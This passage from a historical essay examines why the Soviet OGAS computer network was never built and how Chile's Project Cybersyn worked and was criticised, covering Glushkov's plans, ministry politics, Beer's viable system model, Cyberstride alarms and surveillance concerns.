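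That autumn Kitov went further and proposed a single network of military computing centres that would serve both the army and the economy. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the centres would have little military work in peacetime, so they could work on economic problems then. The media scholar Benjamin Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, thinks Kitov was probably the first person anywhere to propose a nationwide computer network for civilian use.

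In his report, Kitov also sharply criticized the Defence Ministry for neglecting computers. A ministry commission reviewed the report, and Kitov lost his party membership and his job.

The army also had a practical reason to refuse. When civilian economists asked again in the mid-1960s to share a military network, an official told them that the army got all the money it asked for and the economists got none, adding, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Peters points out in *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (BBC, 2016) that the Soviet Union had working military networks throughout this period. Soviet engineers could therefore build a network, at least for a customer that had a large budget and didn't need to ask other ministries for data.

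### Glushkov's design

The project's main champion was Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. In November 1962 Aleksei Kosygin, then first deputy premier, told him to start work on a computerized control system for the economy. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) prints the account Glushkov dictated in January 1982, a few weeks before his death. He felt wronged, so his judgments of his opponents need some caution, but he was present for most of the events he describes.

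Kosygin's commission let Glushkov visit any minister, even just to sit in a corner and watch the minister make decisions. In 1963 he went to at least a hundred mines, factories and farms. Nemchinov and his students had suggested large computing centres in the main cities, where economists would bring their problems and wait for the results. Glushkov thought this was out of date, because his institute was already processing data sent from a research ship in the Atlantic. He wanted people to be able to use the computers from wherever they worked.

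Histories usually describe Glushkov's network as a pyramid, with one centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals at workplaces. Glushkov remembered it as a two-level system and mentioned no separate Moscow centre. At the lower level, about 20,000 small centres, in large enterprises and ministries or shared by groups of small enterprises, would process local economic information. At the upper level, 100 to 200 centres in industrial cities would be joined by lines fast enough to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto one in Moscow.

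The difference affects who controls the data. In a pyramid, Moscow can decide what passes from one region to another. In the network Glushkov described, any user who passed an automatic identity check could call up any item in the data bank from any point, so control would depend on who could pass. He didn't explain who that would be. In principle, anyone with a job might have had a reason to connect. But according to Mamali (2017), in *Benjamin Peters, How Not to Network a Nation*, Glushkov also proposed that the state keep a dossier on every worker. Mamali objects that the state and its secret police would have had far more access to such information than any citizen.

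The network would also have regularly fed data to a set of mathematical models. The state would still make decisions through its plans, as CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains, but the models would predict how supply and demand would balance. If a tractor factory was going to run out of steel in May, for example, planners might find out in March.

In the mid-1970s Glushkov estimated that managing the Soviet economy took about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a year, up from 10¹⁴ in the 1930s, according to Pikhorovich's *Glushkov and His Ideas*. A person without a machine can do perhaps a million a year, so the work would need 10 billion people. A computer running all year would need to do about 320 million operations a second. Glushkov's institute later designed the ES-1766, a 256-processor machine with an estimated speed of half a billion operations a second. Its plans went to the factory in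 1987, five years after his death. By Glushkov's estimate, one such computer could have done the arithmetic for the whole economy, though it would still have needed honestly reported data.

The most radical part of the plan was electronic money. Glushkov wanted to replace paper money with an "electronic receipt", which suited the Marxist prophecy of a communist society without hard currency. According to Malinovsky, Glushkov also wanted to make distribution fairer and prevent graft. Planners could have compared managers' reports with a record of every payment. For example, when the farms of Krasnyi Kholm sent people to Moscow with cash to buy butter, the purchases would have appeared in the system.

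Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, approved the plan except for the electronic money, which he thought would only stir up controversy. Glushkov agreed to leave it out because he thought the models would work without it. He was probably right, but the plan lost a source of data that managers would have found hard to falsify. Glushkov sent the proposal for electronic money separately to the party's Central Committee, which discussed it several times but never adopted it.

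### Alarm in Washington

American intelligence took Soviet cybernetics more seriously than most Soviet ministers did, and the CIA had a task force on it before Kosygin gave Glushkov his instructions. Gerovitch describes the American alarm in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). John J. Ford, who led the task force, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the defence secretary's house on 15 October 1962. During the briefing, news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Five days later, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger warned Kennedy that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole complexes of Soviet industry. He wrote that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

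President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel of experts. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research that American corporations were already doing. He added that the Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data but that nobody had worked out how to use it well. Another member, Herbert Simon, later called the CIA's document a fairy story.

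The agency kept reporting progress anyway. In 1964 it said architects were drawing up plans for a central computing site in Moscow, but Fedorenko's institute, which would have developed the system, was crammed into a few rooms and had no computer. Its first machine, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, arrived in 1967 and was installed in a local high school. The institute's first network consisted of this computer and a better one in Leningrad. In 1966 the CIA counted 350 computer centres that might become nodes of a national network, but few had more than one computer, and none was linked to a network. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

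### Twenty billion rubles, or the price of the paper

Glushkov's commission removed the entire economic part of the draft plan and kept only the network. The removed pages were top secret, so they were burned, and his institute could not keep a copy.

The head of the Central Statistical Administration, Starovsky, opposed even what was left of the plan. He argued that Lenin had founded his agency and that it was coping well. In November 1964 the government gave him the project to rework. His staff counted the documents that passed through two remote offices, in Arkhangelsk and Nukus, and estimated how much computing the same work would take. They concluded that each office needed a computer capable of 2,000 operations a second. Glushkov thought the figure was ridiculous because it was based on the paperwork the offices already did, and he wanted to calculate things that nobody was calculating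 yet.

Another commission rejected the statisticians' version, and the project passed to Gosplan. By 1968 Gosplan had produced only a decree under which each ministry would build its own system, with the idea that these would eventually merge. Glushkov compared the result to *solyanka*, a soup of mixed leftovers. He had once calculated his efficiency as an organizer at 4 percent, because he had to speak to 25 officials before the government would consider a problem.

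Cost was another obstacle. Glushkov told Kosygin that the full system would cost 20 billion rubles, with most of the work spread over three five-year plans, and would be more complicated than the nuclear and space programmes together. He expected the first 5 billion to pay for itself within five years, and the whole programme to bring in at least 100 billion within fifteen. These figures come from his own recollection, and he didn't explain how he calculated the returns. Pikhorovich, who admires him, credits the institute's system at a television factory in Lviv with raising output by 7 percent and cutting inventories by 20 percent. Such results could justify buying a computer for a single factory, but they are weak evidence of what a national network would have earned.

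Glushkov's plan competed with a cheaper reform proposed by Evsei Liberman, Aleksandr Birman and other economists, who wanted to judge enterprises by sales and profit. They told Kosygin that their reform would cost only the paper the decree was printed on, and he chose it in 1965.

The Soviet government clearly didn't save much money by turning down OGAS. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote for the agency, puts spending on automated management systems at 1 billion rubles for 1966 to 1970, 3 to 5 billion for 1971 to 1975 and 6 billion for 1976 to 1980, with another 11 billion planned for 1981 to 1985. The total, 21 to 23 billion, is slightly more than Glushkov had asked for. The comparison is rough, because prices and the definition of a "system" may have changed over twenty years.

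### The Politburo meeting of 1 October 1970

At the end of the 1960s, Soviet leaders learned that the Americans were building ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet later grew. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a senior party leader, and begged him not to create another commission, but Kirilenko created one, with Vladimir Kirillin as chairman and Glushkov as his deputy. The commission proposed a new state committee for improving administration, supported by ten to fifteen research institutes, to build OGAS. Every member agreed except Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister.

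The Politburo met in Stalin's former office on 1 October 1970. Brezhnev, the party leader, was away at an anniversary in Baku, and Kosygin, the premier, was at the funeral of Egypt's president Nasser. Mikhail Suslov chaired the meeting. Before the discussion, Kirillin whispered to Glushkov that something had happened, but he didn't know exactly what.

Kirillin and Glushkov spoke first, and Glushkov answered many questions. Garbuzov then described a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer played music when a hen laid an egg and switched the lights on and off. He said that egg production had gone up, and that the country should automate all its poultry farms before it thought about anything as foolish as a system for the whole government. Glushkov laughed, Garbuzov told him off, and Suslov told Garbuzov that he wasn't the chairman.

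The Politburo then adopted a counterproposal that made the new committee a department of the existing State Committee on Science and Technology, dropped the economic models, and reduced the programme to a network of computing centres. Suslov admitted that they might be making a mistake, but thought the full plan was too revolutionary to carry out then. Glushkov replied that the economy would be in such trouble by the second half of the 1970s that they would have to return to the question. Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* quotes Peters's summary that the Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" the project.

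The Calvert Journal puts much of the blame on the absence of Brezhnev and Kosygin, who had promised their support. But Glushkov heard two years later that Garbuzov had already turned Kosygin against the new committee by warning him that the party's Central Committee would use it to monitor the government's economic decisions. If that is true, Kosygin might not have helped even if he had been there. It would also suggest that Garbuzov talked about hens in his speech because he wanted to stop the committee.

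In November Kirilenko offered Glushkov a post as Kirillin's first deputy, responsible for carrying out the reduced programme. Glushkov refused, saying that nobody could build even a simple rocket from that position, let alone a new system of economic administration. The job went to Dmitri Zhimerin, and Glushkov became scientific supervisor of the main institute.

### Every ministry builds its own

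The party congress of 1971 officially endorsed OGAS, which by then retained little of Glushkov's plan. Ministries built the systems they wanted. Glushkov's institute had developed a standard design for factories, and a decree required 600 systems based on it in nine defence ministries. Only the Ministry of Machine Building used the standard widely. Ministries that already had their own systems saw no reason to change.

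In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Gerovitch describes the ministries as fiefdoms with disconnected, incompatible computer systems. The computers also increased paperwork. By his figures, the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s, or some 3,000 for every citizen. These figures are probably imprecise, but there is other evidence of heavy paperwork. For example, a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

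By the end of 1985, the Soviet Union had 3,672 enterprise management systems for about 44,000 industrial enterprises. According to the CIA, most of these systems did little more than accounting, and few had a direct connection to a ministry or regional network. The computers were slow, unreliable and scarce, and the ordinary phone network carried much of the data. A director who installed a system risked disrupting production and missing the plan's targets.

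Managers also had a reason to dislike a system that worked. The CIA's contractor concluded that computerized systems threatened managers' ability to control and manipulate information. Many managers had hidden spare capacity or padded results before there were computers, and this would have been harder if their superiors could look directly at stock and production records. The contractor expected more resistance to newer systems that would connect factory-floor machines to management, because such tight links "leave little room for error or obfuscation". The resistance was not purely selfish, since under the ratchet a manager whose records showed what the factory could really make would get a higher target the next year.

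Glushkov kept trying to get OGAS built. Before the party congress of 1976, officials wanted to remove the word OGAS from the resolution. He kept it in by proposing that ministries build their systems first and unite them later, much as Gosplan had suggested in 1968. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, published his article "For the Whole Country" in December 1981. While he was dictating his memoirs in intensive care, an assistant to the defence minister came to ask whether the minister could help. Glushkov answered, "Ask him for a tank." He died on 30 January 1982.

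### Rivals, reformers and missing prices

Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames the failure of OGAS on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. ARPANET had well-managed state subsidies and collaborative researchers, while Soviet ministries fought over budgets and jurisdiction. Peters writes that the capitalists behaved like socialists and the socialists like capitalists. The evidence for his explanation is strong. The army refused to share its network, the statistical administration and Gosplan each wanted control of the new one, and the finance minister cut down a committee that might have become a rival.

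But the same government built rockets and nuclear weapons, and its ministries were presumably just as jealous then. Glushkov thought those programmes succeeded because each had a patron in the Politburo who could settle disputes at once. That explains part of the difference, but OGAS also needed access to the ministries' account books, while a rocket programme needed only their money, metal and engineers. Every ministry therefore had something to lose if OGAS succeeded.

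Gerovitch's explanation starts from this conflict. His 2008 article, summarized in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, examines the politics of proposals that seemed purely technical. The cyberneticians wanted to reform the government with a tool whose uses the government would define. The decisions of 1964 and 1970 fit this explanation well, because both times officials kept the computers and removed the models that might have changed how officials worked. It also explains why the ministries could spend billions on computers without changing who decided what. Gerovitch adds that ARPANET was feasible perhaps because it had the humble goal of letting research groups share computers and was not expected to run the American economy.

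A different view is that computers could not make up for the Soviet economy's lack of market prices. The reformers of 1965 leaned this way when they asked for success to be measured by sales and profit, and Hayek's knowledge objection leads to the same conclusion. The CIA's contractor also found that American firms bought computers under pressure from competitors and vendors and were free to choose what suited them, while Soviet enterprises mostly had neither the pressure nor the freedom.

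This is a good reason to doubt that OGAS would have worked as promised, since a faster network would still have carried distorted reports to Moscow. It's a weaker explanation of why nobody built it, because Garbuzov and Starovsky did not object that the plan lacked prices. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) calls the market reform "ill-fated" and treats OGAS as its technological successor, so Soviet leaders tried parts of both without completing either.

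Poor equipment also played a part. According to a Soviet source cited by the CIA's contractor, the hardware for a national network was not available in the mid-1960s. But the government decided which computers to build and who received them, and it kept refusing the full plan after computers had improved. Peters and Gerovitch together explain the refusal best, and the equipment shortage helps explain why even the reduced network advanced so slowly.

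### What would OGAS have pursued?

The economic part of the early draft no longer exists, so nobody can check whether its models had an objective function. Glushkov's own descriptions focus mainly on making the economy visible. He believed computers would let people grasp the whole economy at a single glance, as members of an ancient subsistence community could. This would address the planners' oversight problem but leave the specification problem to the party leadership and the economists at Fedorenko's institute, who were still arguing over what an optimal plan should maximize.

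Mikhail Botvinnik, a chess champion and engineer, thought a program could take over more of the judgment. He proposed regulating the Soviet economy with software modelled on his chess program, Pioneer, but this proposal also failed. Somebody has to choose the goal of an economic program, whereas the rules of chess set the goal for a chess program.

OGAS would have let a planner who suspected a factory check its records without waiting for the director's report. The system would also have held dossiers on the factory's workers, but Glushkov's account mentions no way for them to challenge a bad target, or for shoppers to report that shoes didn't fit. Workers and shoppers could not have debated the design before 1977, because by his account it was secret until then. If the Politburo had chosen a foolish objective, the network would have helped to enforce it more thoroughly.

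By the mid-1980s some Soviet designers were moving away from central control. The most ambitious new system in the CIA study was being developed at the Academy of Sciences' computing centre in Novosibirsk. It would leave more decisions to local managers and restrict the data sent to their superiors, an idea that Chile's planners had tried in the early 1970s. The CIA's contractor thought that directors might be more willing to use optimization if they expected less supervision from above. They could then use the computer to calculate how much their factories could really make without the ministry seeing the result.

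## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

Chile's government turned to computers because it had taken over more factories than it knew how to run. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970 and promised to transform the economy by legal and democratic means. According to *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014), workers sometimes seized factories themselves, even against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms that the state took over in the first year were on its original list. The government replaced the managers with appointees called interventors. It divided these posts equally among the coalition parties, whether or not each party had enough capable people, and some workers refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party.

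By the end of 1971, according to Medina, the state was running twelve of the country's twenty largest companies. CORFO, the state development corporation, was responsible for managing them but had no experience of managing major industries. Its third-ranking official was Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer. As a student, Flores had read the books of Stafford Beer, a British specialist in applying cybernetics to management, and had worked on Chilean projects for Beer's consulting firm. In July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer for advice. Beer offered to give up other contracts and arrived in November, for a fee of 500 dollars a day.

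Beer explained his plan to Allende on 12 November. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, easily followed Beer's comparison with the human nervous system. According to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), Allende insisted that the system be decentralizing, open to workers' participation and anti-bureaucratic. When Beer reached the top box of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." Beer told this story, and his interpreter later confirmed it.

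### Ashby's law and the five levels

Beer built on the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had formulated in the 1950s. A system's variety is the number of different states it can be in. According to the law, a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls. *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of a factory robot that receives seven types of boxes. The robot has to tell all seven apart and have a suitable action for each.

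An economy has too many possible states for a central planner to prepare a response to each. If five indicators describe a factory, and each can be low, normal or high, the factory has 3⁵ = 243 possible states. Two factories together have 243², or 59,049, and a hundred have about 10²³⁸. Each factory manager, however, only has to cope with 243. Beer concluded that the centre should leave most problems to the people nearest to them, connect the factories so that they could adjust to each other, and step in only where this failed. He defined control as self-regulation and regarded control by command as crude coercion.

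This is close to Hayek's knowledge objection. Hancock notes that Hayek and Beer met once, at a symposium on self-organization in Illinois in 1960, and that both spent the next decade trying to apply self-organization to economic institutions. But Hayek relied on prices and Beer on alarms, which carry less information. A price shows roughly how much effort is worth spending to save a material, while an alarm shows only that something is abnormal.

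Beer called his design the viable system model. It has five levels, which he thought any organization needed in order to survive.

| Level | In one enterprise | In CORFO | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual plants | Committees for textiles, steel and other sectors | Run production and solve their own problems |
| 2 | Information unit | Telex network and computer | Carry indicators between the units and up to level 3 |
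| 3 | Operations manager | General management | Keep daily operations in balance |
| 4 | Deputy manager for development | Operations room and economic simulator | Plan ahead, and connect daily operations with the top |
| 5 | Interventor and governing council | Executive vice-president | Set the overall direction and the level of production |

The model is recursive, meaning each unit at level 1 contains the same five levels on a smaller scale. A plant sits inside an enterprise, the enterprise inside a sector, and the sector inside the national economy. Beer also applied the model to the individual worker and the cell.

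A problem went to the next level only if the level below failed to solve it within a set time. This rule was the most important part of the system for a government that had promised decentralization, and Beer called the choice of time limits "designing freedom". Suppose a machine broke down at a spinning mill whose customers held four days' stock of yarn. The mill could safely have three days to repair it before the problem moved up, but with a limit of a week, the customers' looms would stop first. A limit of one hour would leave the mill hardly any freedom.

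The model described how firms should work, not how they did. Almost no Chilean state enterprise had anything like level 4, and Medina found no evidence that their management followed the model.

### One computer and four projects

Beer made eleven visits of about two weeks each, and by March 1972 the Chilean team had grown from 10 to 35 people. Their system had four parts and used a single mainframe computer.

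The first part, Cybernet, was a network of telex machines, which are typewriters that send text over telephone lines or other links. As Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn*, the national telecommunications company had 400 uninstalled machines in storage, bought by the previous government. Beer promised real-time control in his early reports, but each enterprise sent its figures only once a day, and the team had to keep reminding managers to do it. Some managers joined for the free telex machine, and owners of private factories asked for one too. Cybernet was the only part the government came to use regularly.

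The second part, Cyberstride, was the software that looked for abnormal figures. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version in London, while a Chilean group under Isaquino Benadof worked on the permanent one. The first results appeared on 21 March 1972. Users of the first mainframe had to wait more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy machine. Raúl Espejo, the project's Chilean director, recalls that data and reports still took a few days, which the team called "almost real time". *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (Espejo, 2022) describes this and the later history. By May 1973 Cybersyn covered, at least partly, 26.7 percent of the nationalized enterprises, and these brought in half of the sector's revenue.

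The third part was CHECO, short for Chilean Economy, a simulator meant to let ministers try out policies before adopting them. Ron Anderton did most of the work in England, using a simulation language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The results were disappointing when the team tested the model against national statistics. Beer's group blamed the age of the statistics, which took about six months to compile. They may have been right, but a faulty model would also have given poor results, and CHECO remained an experiment that never got far enough for the team to find out which it was.

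The operations room was the fourth part and is the reason most people have heard of the project. Its designer, Gui Bonsiepe, recalls in the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Project Cybersyn* that he at first asked Beer why a few tables, chairs and a projector wouldn't be enough. His group built a hexagonal room with seven white fibreglass chairs, each with buttons on one armrest and an ashtray on the other. The screens looked like computer monitors but showed slides from projectors behind the wall. Graphic designers drew the charts by hand, so the figures were only as current as the latest slide. Allende visited the prototype on 30 December 1972. The heat had disrupted the electronics, and when he pressed a button the wrong slide appeared. He told the team to keep going, but nobody ever used the room to run the economy.

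### From a cotton mill to the alarm panel

One indicator was absenteeism, the share of employees missing on a given day, which Beer's team used as a measure of "social unease". The following figures are invented, but the steps follow the design.

A cotton mill has 400 workers, of whom about 20, or 5 percent, are normally absent. Visiting engineers have set the acceptable range at 3 to 8 percent. On Monday 60 workers, or 15 percent, are absent. A clerk sends the figure by telex to an operator in Santiago, and someone enters it into the computer.

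Cyberstride now has to work out whether Monday was just a bad day. It used a method of Bayesian forecasting, which keeps several explanations open and shifts weight between them as new figures arrive. The jump may be a one-off, a lasting move to a new level, or the start of a trend. To keep the arithmetic short, take only the first two, and suppose that four jumps in five are one-offs. If Monday was a one-off, there is a 10 percent chance that Tuesday's figure will be high as well; if the change is lasting, the chance is 90 percent. When Tuesday's figure does turn out high, the probability of a lasting change is

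(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

After a third high figure on Wednesday it is 0.95. Waiting for several figures is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but if each one takes three days to get through the telex room and the computer, the manager doesn't learn until Saturday that looms were idle on Monday.

Shalizi (2022), in a critical essay also called *Project Cybersyn*, thinks the delay made Cyberstride fail completely as an early warning system. The delay also helps explain why managers were slow to send figures. People who could tell them little new about their own factories were asking them for data every day.

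In the design, the alarm goes first to the mill's interventor, who has a fixed time to deal with the absences in any way that seems suitable. If they continue, the alarm goes to the textile committee and then to CORFO's general management. By then it is also displayed in the operations room, where a technician behind the wall puts up a strip of acrylic tape with the mill's name, the index and an arrow pointing up. The strip goes on a green panel if the problem is at the level of the enterprise, yellow for the sector and red for the branch of industry.

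The staff did not follow this procedure. Benadof remembered processing the figures each afternoon and sending the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. Telexes quoted in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* show staff alerting the enterprise, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. The accounts differ on whether the factory got the message, but in both CORFO knew at once. Nothing in the system enforced the waiting time, which was supposed to protect the factory's freedom.

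After an alarm, someone still had to find out whether the workers were ill, on strike or stranded without a bus, and then do something about it. For this reason, Shalizi says that Cybersyn was in no sense a planning system. It had no objective function and couldn't choose between two uses of the same steel. It was meant to keep each indicator within the range that engineers had defined as normal, so the specification problem became deciding which indicators to watch and what range to count as normal.

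Cybersyn mostly tracked production, so a mill's figures could all stay within their ranges while inflation, hoarding and the black market emptied the shops. Medina describes the engineers as modelling an economy that kept changing, with only some of the variables they needed. Sergio Bitar, who had been Allende's mining minister, later explained the government's failure in Ashby's terms. He wrote that the reforms had disrupted the market's self-regulation and so increased the economy's variety, and that the government did not expand its own controls fast enough to replace that self-regulation.

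### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972 forty thousand truck owners went on strike against the government. They stopped carrying food, fuel and raw materials and blocked the roads, sometimes violently. Shopkeepers, professional associations and bank employees joined them, and the United States government gave substantial financial support.

Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines, many of them already installed by Cybersyn, connected the centres. Twenty machines ran at once in CORFO's telex room, and Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. A factory would report that it was running out of fuel, and CORFO would pass the message to enterprises that might have some. Other messages gave the locations of spare parts, free trucks and open roads. Gustavo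 Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with letting the government coordinate the 200 trucks whose operators were still loyal to it, while about 40,000 truck owners were on strike.

Besides the telex network, the government had a great deal of help from workers, who kept factories open, defended them against attacks, converted machines to new tasks and distributed goods through their neighbourhoods. The strike ended on 2 November with a political settlement in which Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. Participants inside and outside the Cybersyn team agreed that the telex network had helped the government survive. Shalizi accepts that it gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but points out that the government used neither Cyberstride nor the operations room, and that telegrams would have worked as well.

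During the October 1972 strike, managers used Cybersyn's telex network to match factories that lacked fuel with others that had some. This was much like the direct communication between factories that Stafford Beer wanted. The telex messages were also more useful than the daily indicators because people wrote them in words. A manager could ask for a truck in Valparaíso, which the numerical indicators could not express.

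After the strike CORFO produced a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks and sent it to the palace by hand. Its figures were a few days old, a large improvement on the earlier delay of six months. Flores became economy minister, and the experience made him more doubtful of technology. Cybersyn could do nothing about falling copper prices, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of a coup. In August 1973 the truck owners struck again. The telex network could again show which roads were open, but it couldn't protect trucks, buses and trains, and by the middle of the month 20 people had been killed.

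### A dial for the living room

Beer drew the opposite lesson from the strike and wanted to extend cybernetics to much more of public life. He had already proposed one such extension, Project Cyberfolk, in March 1972. A sample of households would each receive an "algedonic meter", from the Greek for pain and pleasure, with a dial they could turn to show how satisfied they were. While a politician spoke on television, the combined reading would go to the government or the studio. Beer hoped that a government that could see discontent immediately would respond to it instead of repressing it. The team built a few prototypes, but Beer never explained in much detail how the signals would travel.

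A single needle showing the average of all households' dials is easy to misread. If half the households set their dials to 90 and the other half to 10, the average is 50, the same as if everybody were indifferent. The needle may fall during a speech about food because viewers dislike the policy, the speaker or the queue they stood in that morning, and each of these calls for a different response. In a vote on a specific proposal, it is at least clear what question people are answering.

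The meters would also have been easy to manipulate. Parties could tell their supporters to turn the dial all the way up or down, which takes no effort, so the best organized group would have the most influence. Ministers who watched the needle would learn to give speeches that moved it, and by Goodhart's law it would then become a worse measure of whether people's lives were improving. Developers who train AI systems on human votes face the same temptation to pursue approval directly.

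Surveillance is the worst of these dangers. If the receiving station's operators can tell the meters apart, they can record which households disliked the president. Engineers could reduce the risk by adding up the readings before they leave the neighbourhood, but citizens would have to trust that they had done so. Allende's supporters would have had as much to fear as his opponents, because if such records had existed on 11 September 1973, the army would have found a list of the homes that liked his speeches.

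### Who chose the indicators?

In a February 1973 lecture, Beer said he was designing his systems, which he called the "people's tools", for Chilean workers and in consultation with them. Espejo also writes that engineers agreed on the indicators with managers and workers. If this was usual, workers had some control over what the government could see about their factory and when it would intervene.

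Medina found something different in her interviews and the project's letters. Engineers from CORFO and the state technology institute visited each factory, talked to people there, selected about five indicators and set how long the factory would have to solve a problem. They were told to work with the workers' committees, but Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, recalled that engineers often condescended to workers or dealt only with the management. Most workers never learned that the system existed. In April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and that the result might be more bureaucracy.

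Kohn's account seems more likely, though both may be true of different factories, and Kohn knew the textile sector best. He described what he had seen on the factory floor, and he complained of it at the time, when he had no historical reputation to defend. Espejo was mostly at headquarters and wrote almost fifty years later. The engineers' methods also support Kohn's account. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* compares their time studies with Taylorism, a factory management system that broke work into measured steps and gave managers more control over it.

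Workers used the figures in at least one factory, the electrical appliance maker Mademsa, where they cited the production indices when they asked for bonuses. The interventor there, Raimundo Beca, also headed the national computer company, and the factory dropped Cybersyn when he left. If workers elsewhere had started using the indices to seek bonuses, they would have had an interest in the system and a reason to improve the numbers by any means they could, as Soviet managers did.

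After the strike, Beer argued that workers should build the factory models themselves, since nobody knew a plant better than someone who had spent a lifetime in it. This would have answered much of the criticism but not settled who speaks for the workers, because a study of participation in Allende's Chile found that elected representatives tended to grow apart from the people they represented. Beer also had a rather narrow idea of a worker. He gave the operations room large buttons so that factory workers could use it without typing, and was pleased that this removed "the girl", a typist who was also a worker, from between the decision-maker and the machine. The team prepared courses to teach workers to use the system, but the coup came before anyone could see the results.

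### Big Brother or a dashboard

The public first heard of Cybersyn from its critics. On 7 January 1973 the British *Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and claimed that a system for controlling an entire economy was secretly in operation. The Chilean magazine *Ercilla* wrote of Mr Beer's "Big Brother". *Qué Pasa*, further to the right, said that the government was controlling Chileans by computer and asked whether the computers had studied inflation, shortages and queues. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert, refused to believe that anyone could build such a system in a few months in Chile's "strange and primitive" computing environment, and said it was good for humanity that the system was still only a nightmare.

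Beer answered Grosch well, correctly pointing out that the system used simple equipment such as telex machines, had talented programmers in London and Santiago, and left much of the work to people. This was also a reason to doubt the *Observer*'s claim that a computer ran Chile, since the program only flagged unusual numbers.

His answer to the charge of oppression was weaker. He called the choice between centralization and decentralization a myth, because no living body could survive at either extreme. He admitted that alarms limited a factory's freedom, but argued that a body can't risk an organ failing without warning. The comparison is flawed because organs, unlike workers, have no interests of their own and can't strike or judge whether their targets are reasonable.

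When Beer sent the Chilean team a draft of his February lecture, Espejo replied that a cybernetics that looked at control but ignored power might serve "social repression". He also suggested that a society may need some instability to progress. The second point was awkward for a government that wanted a revolution but was building a system to keep everything within its normal range. Beer answered that he couldn't write his next book in one lecture.

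A few weeks later, the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems for them. In April he warned in a report that his tools could become instruments of oppression if a government adopted them without the new form of organization. In his podcast *The Santiago Boys*, Evgeny Morozov goes further and finds the same technological architecture in Operation Condor, the campaign in which South American dictatorships hunted their opponents across borders. Figueroa (2023), in *The Political Sins of Cybernetics*, considers this the podcast's main contribution and a warning to enthusiasts of big-data socialism.

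Shalizi has almost the opposite worry, that there was much less to Cybersyn than either its admirers or its enemies believed. He thinks a finished version would have been an early "dashboard", a display that tracks performance indicators and flags changes. It can be useful if it measures the right things and someone can act on them. Whether it is democratic depends on who sees it, who decides and to whom they answer. A dashboard also depends on honest figures, a problem that he says Medina's book never mentions and that may not have occurred to the team. As long as Cybersyn had little influence, managers had little reason to falsify anything. If they had started to face inspectors after an alarm or receive bonuses after a good week, they would have had the same reasons to falsify figures as Soviet managers, although Cybersyn collected fewer figures than OGAS would have.

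Espejo concedes that some criticism of the technology is fair, but argues that the project's great contribution was the viable system model, which he went on to use with companies for decades. That may be so, but it does little to show that the model worked in Chile. The staff there skipped its most distinctive rule, which was that superiors should wait before intervening.

### After 11 September

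On 8 September 1973 Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. The army overthrew him three days later, and he died in the palace that afternoon. Espejo and a colleague carried four packets of project documents out of CORFO. Officers questioned members of the team and tried to understand the system. They then lost interest and dismantled the room, and one soldier stabbed each slide with a knife.

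Nobody can know whether a faster connection to the computer would have made the alarms useful, whether managers would have kept reporting honestly, or whether workers who had taken the courses would have insisted on choosing the indicators. Nobody can know, either, how long the government would have tolerated factories that did not report their problems to it during an economic crisis. The government's survival was in doubt even without the coup, so the project might have ended soon anyway.

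The closest thing to a sequel was in Uruguay in the late 1980s, where engineers and statisticians under Victor Ganón used a descendant of Cyberstride to track performance indicators for President Julio María Sanguinetti. Espejo was impressed by the system's influence on national decisions, but he found no sign that the viable system model had changed how Uruguay was governed. The president had what businesses by then called an executive information system, which is more or less the dashboard that Shalizi describes. Uruguay's government wasn't trying to build socialism or give workers more say, so its experience can't show what Chile's government would have done with the same software.

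## Cockshott and Cottrell's plan calculated in labour time

Cybersyn's staff could see when a cotton mill was performing poorly, but they could not use the system to work out how much cloth Chile needed. In *Towards a New Socialism*, Cockshott and Cottrell (1993) proposed a way to answer such questions for a whole economy. Planners would measure the cost of everything in hours of work, workers would receive their pay in hours, and planners would correct the plan in response to shoppers' spending.

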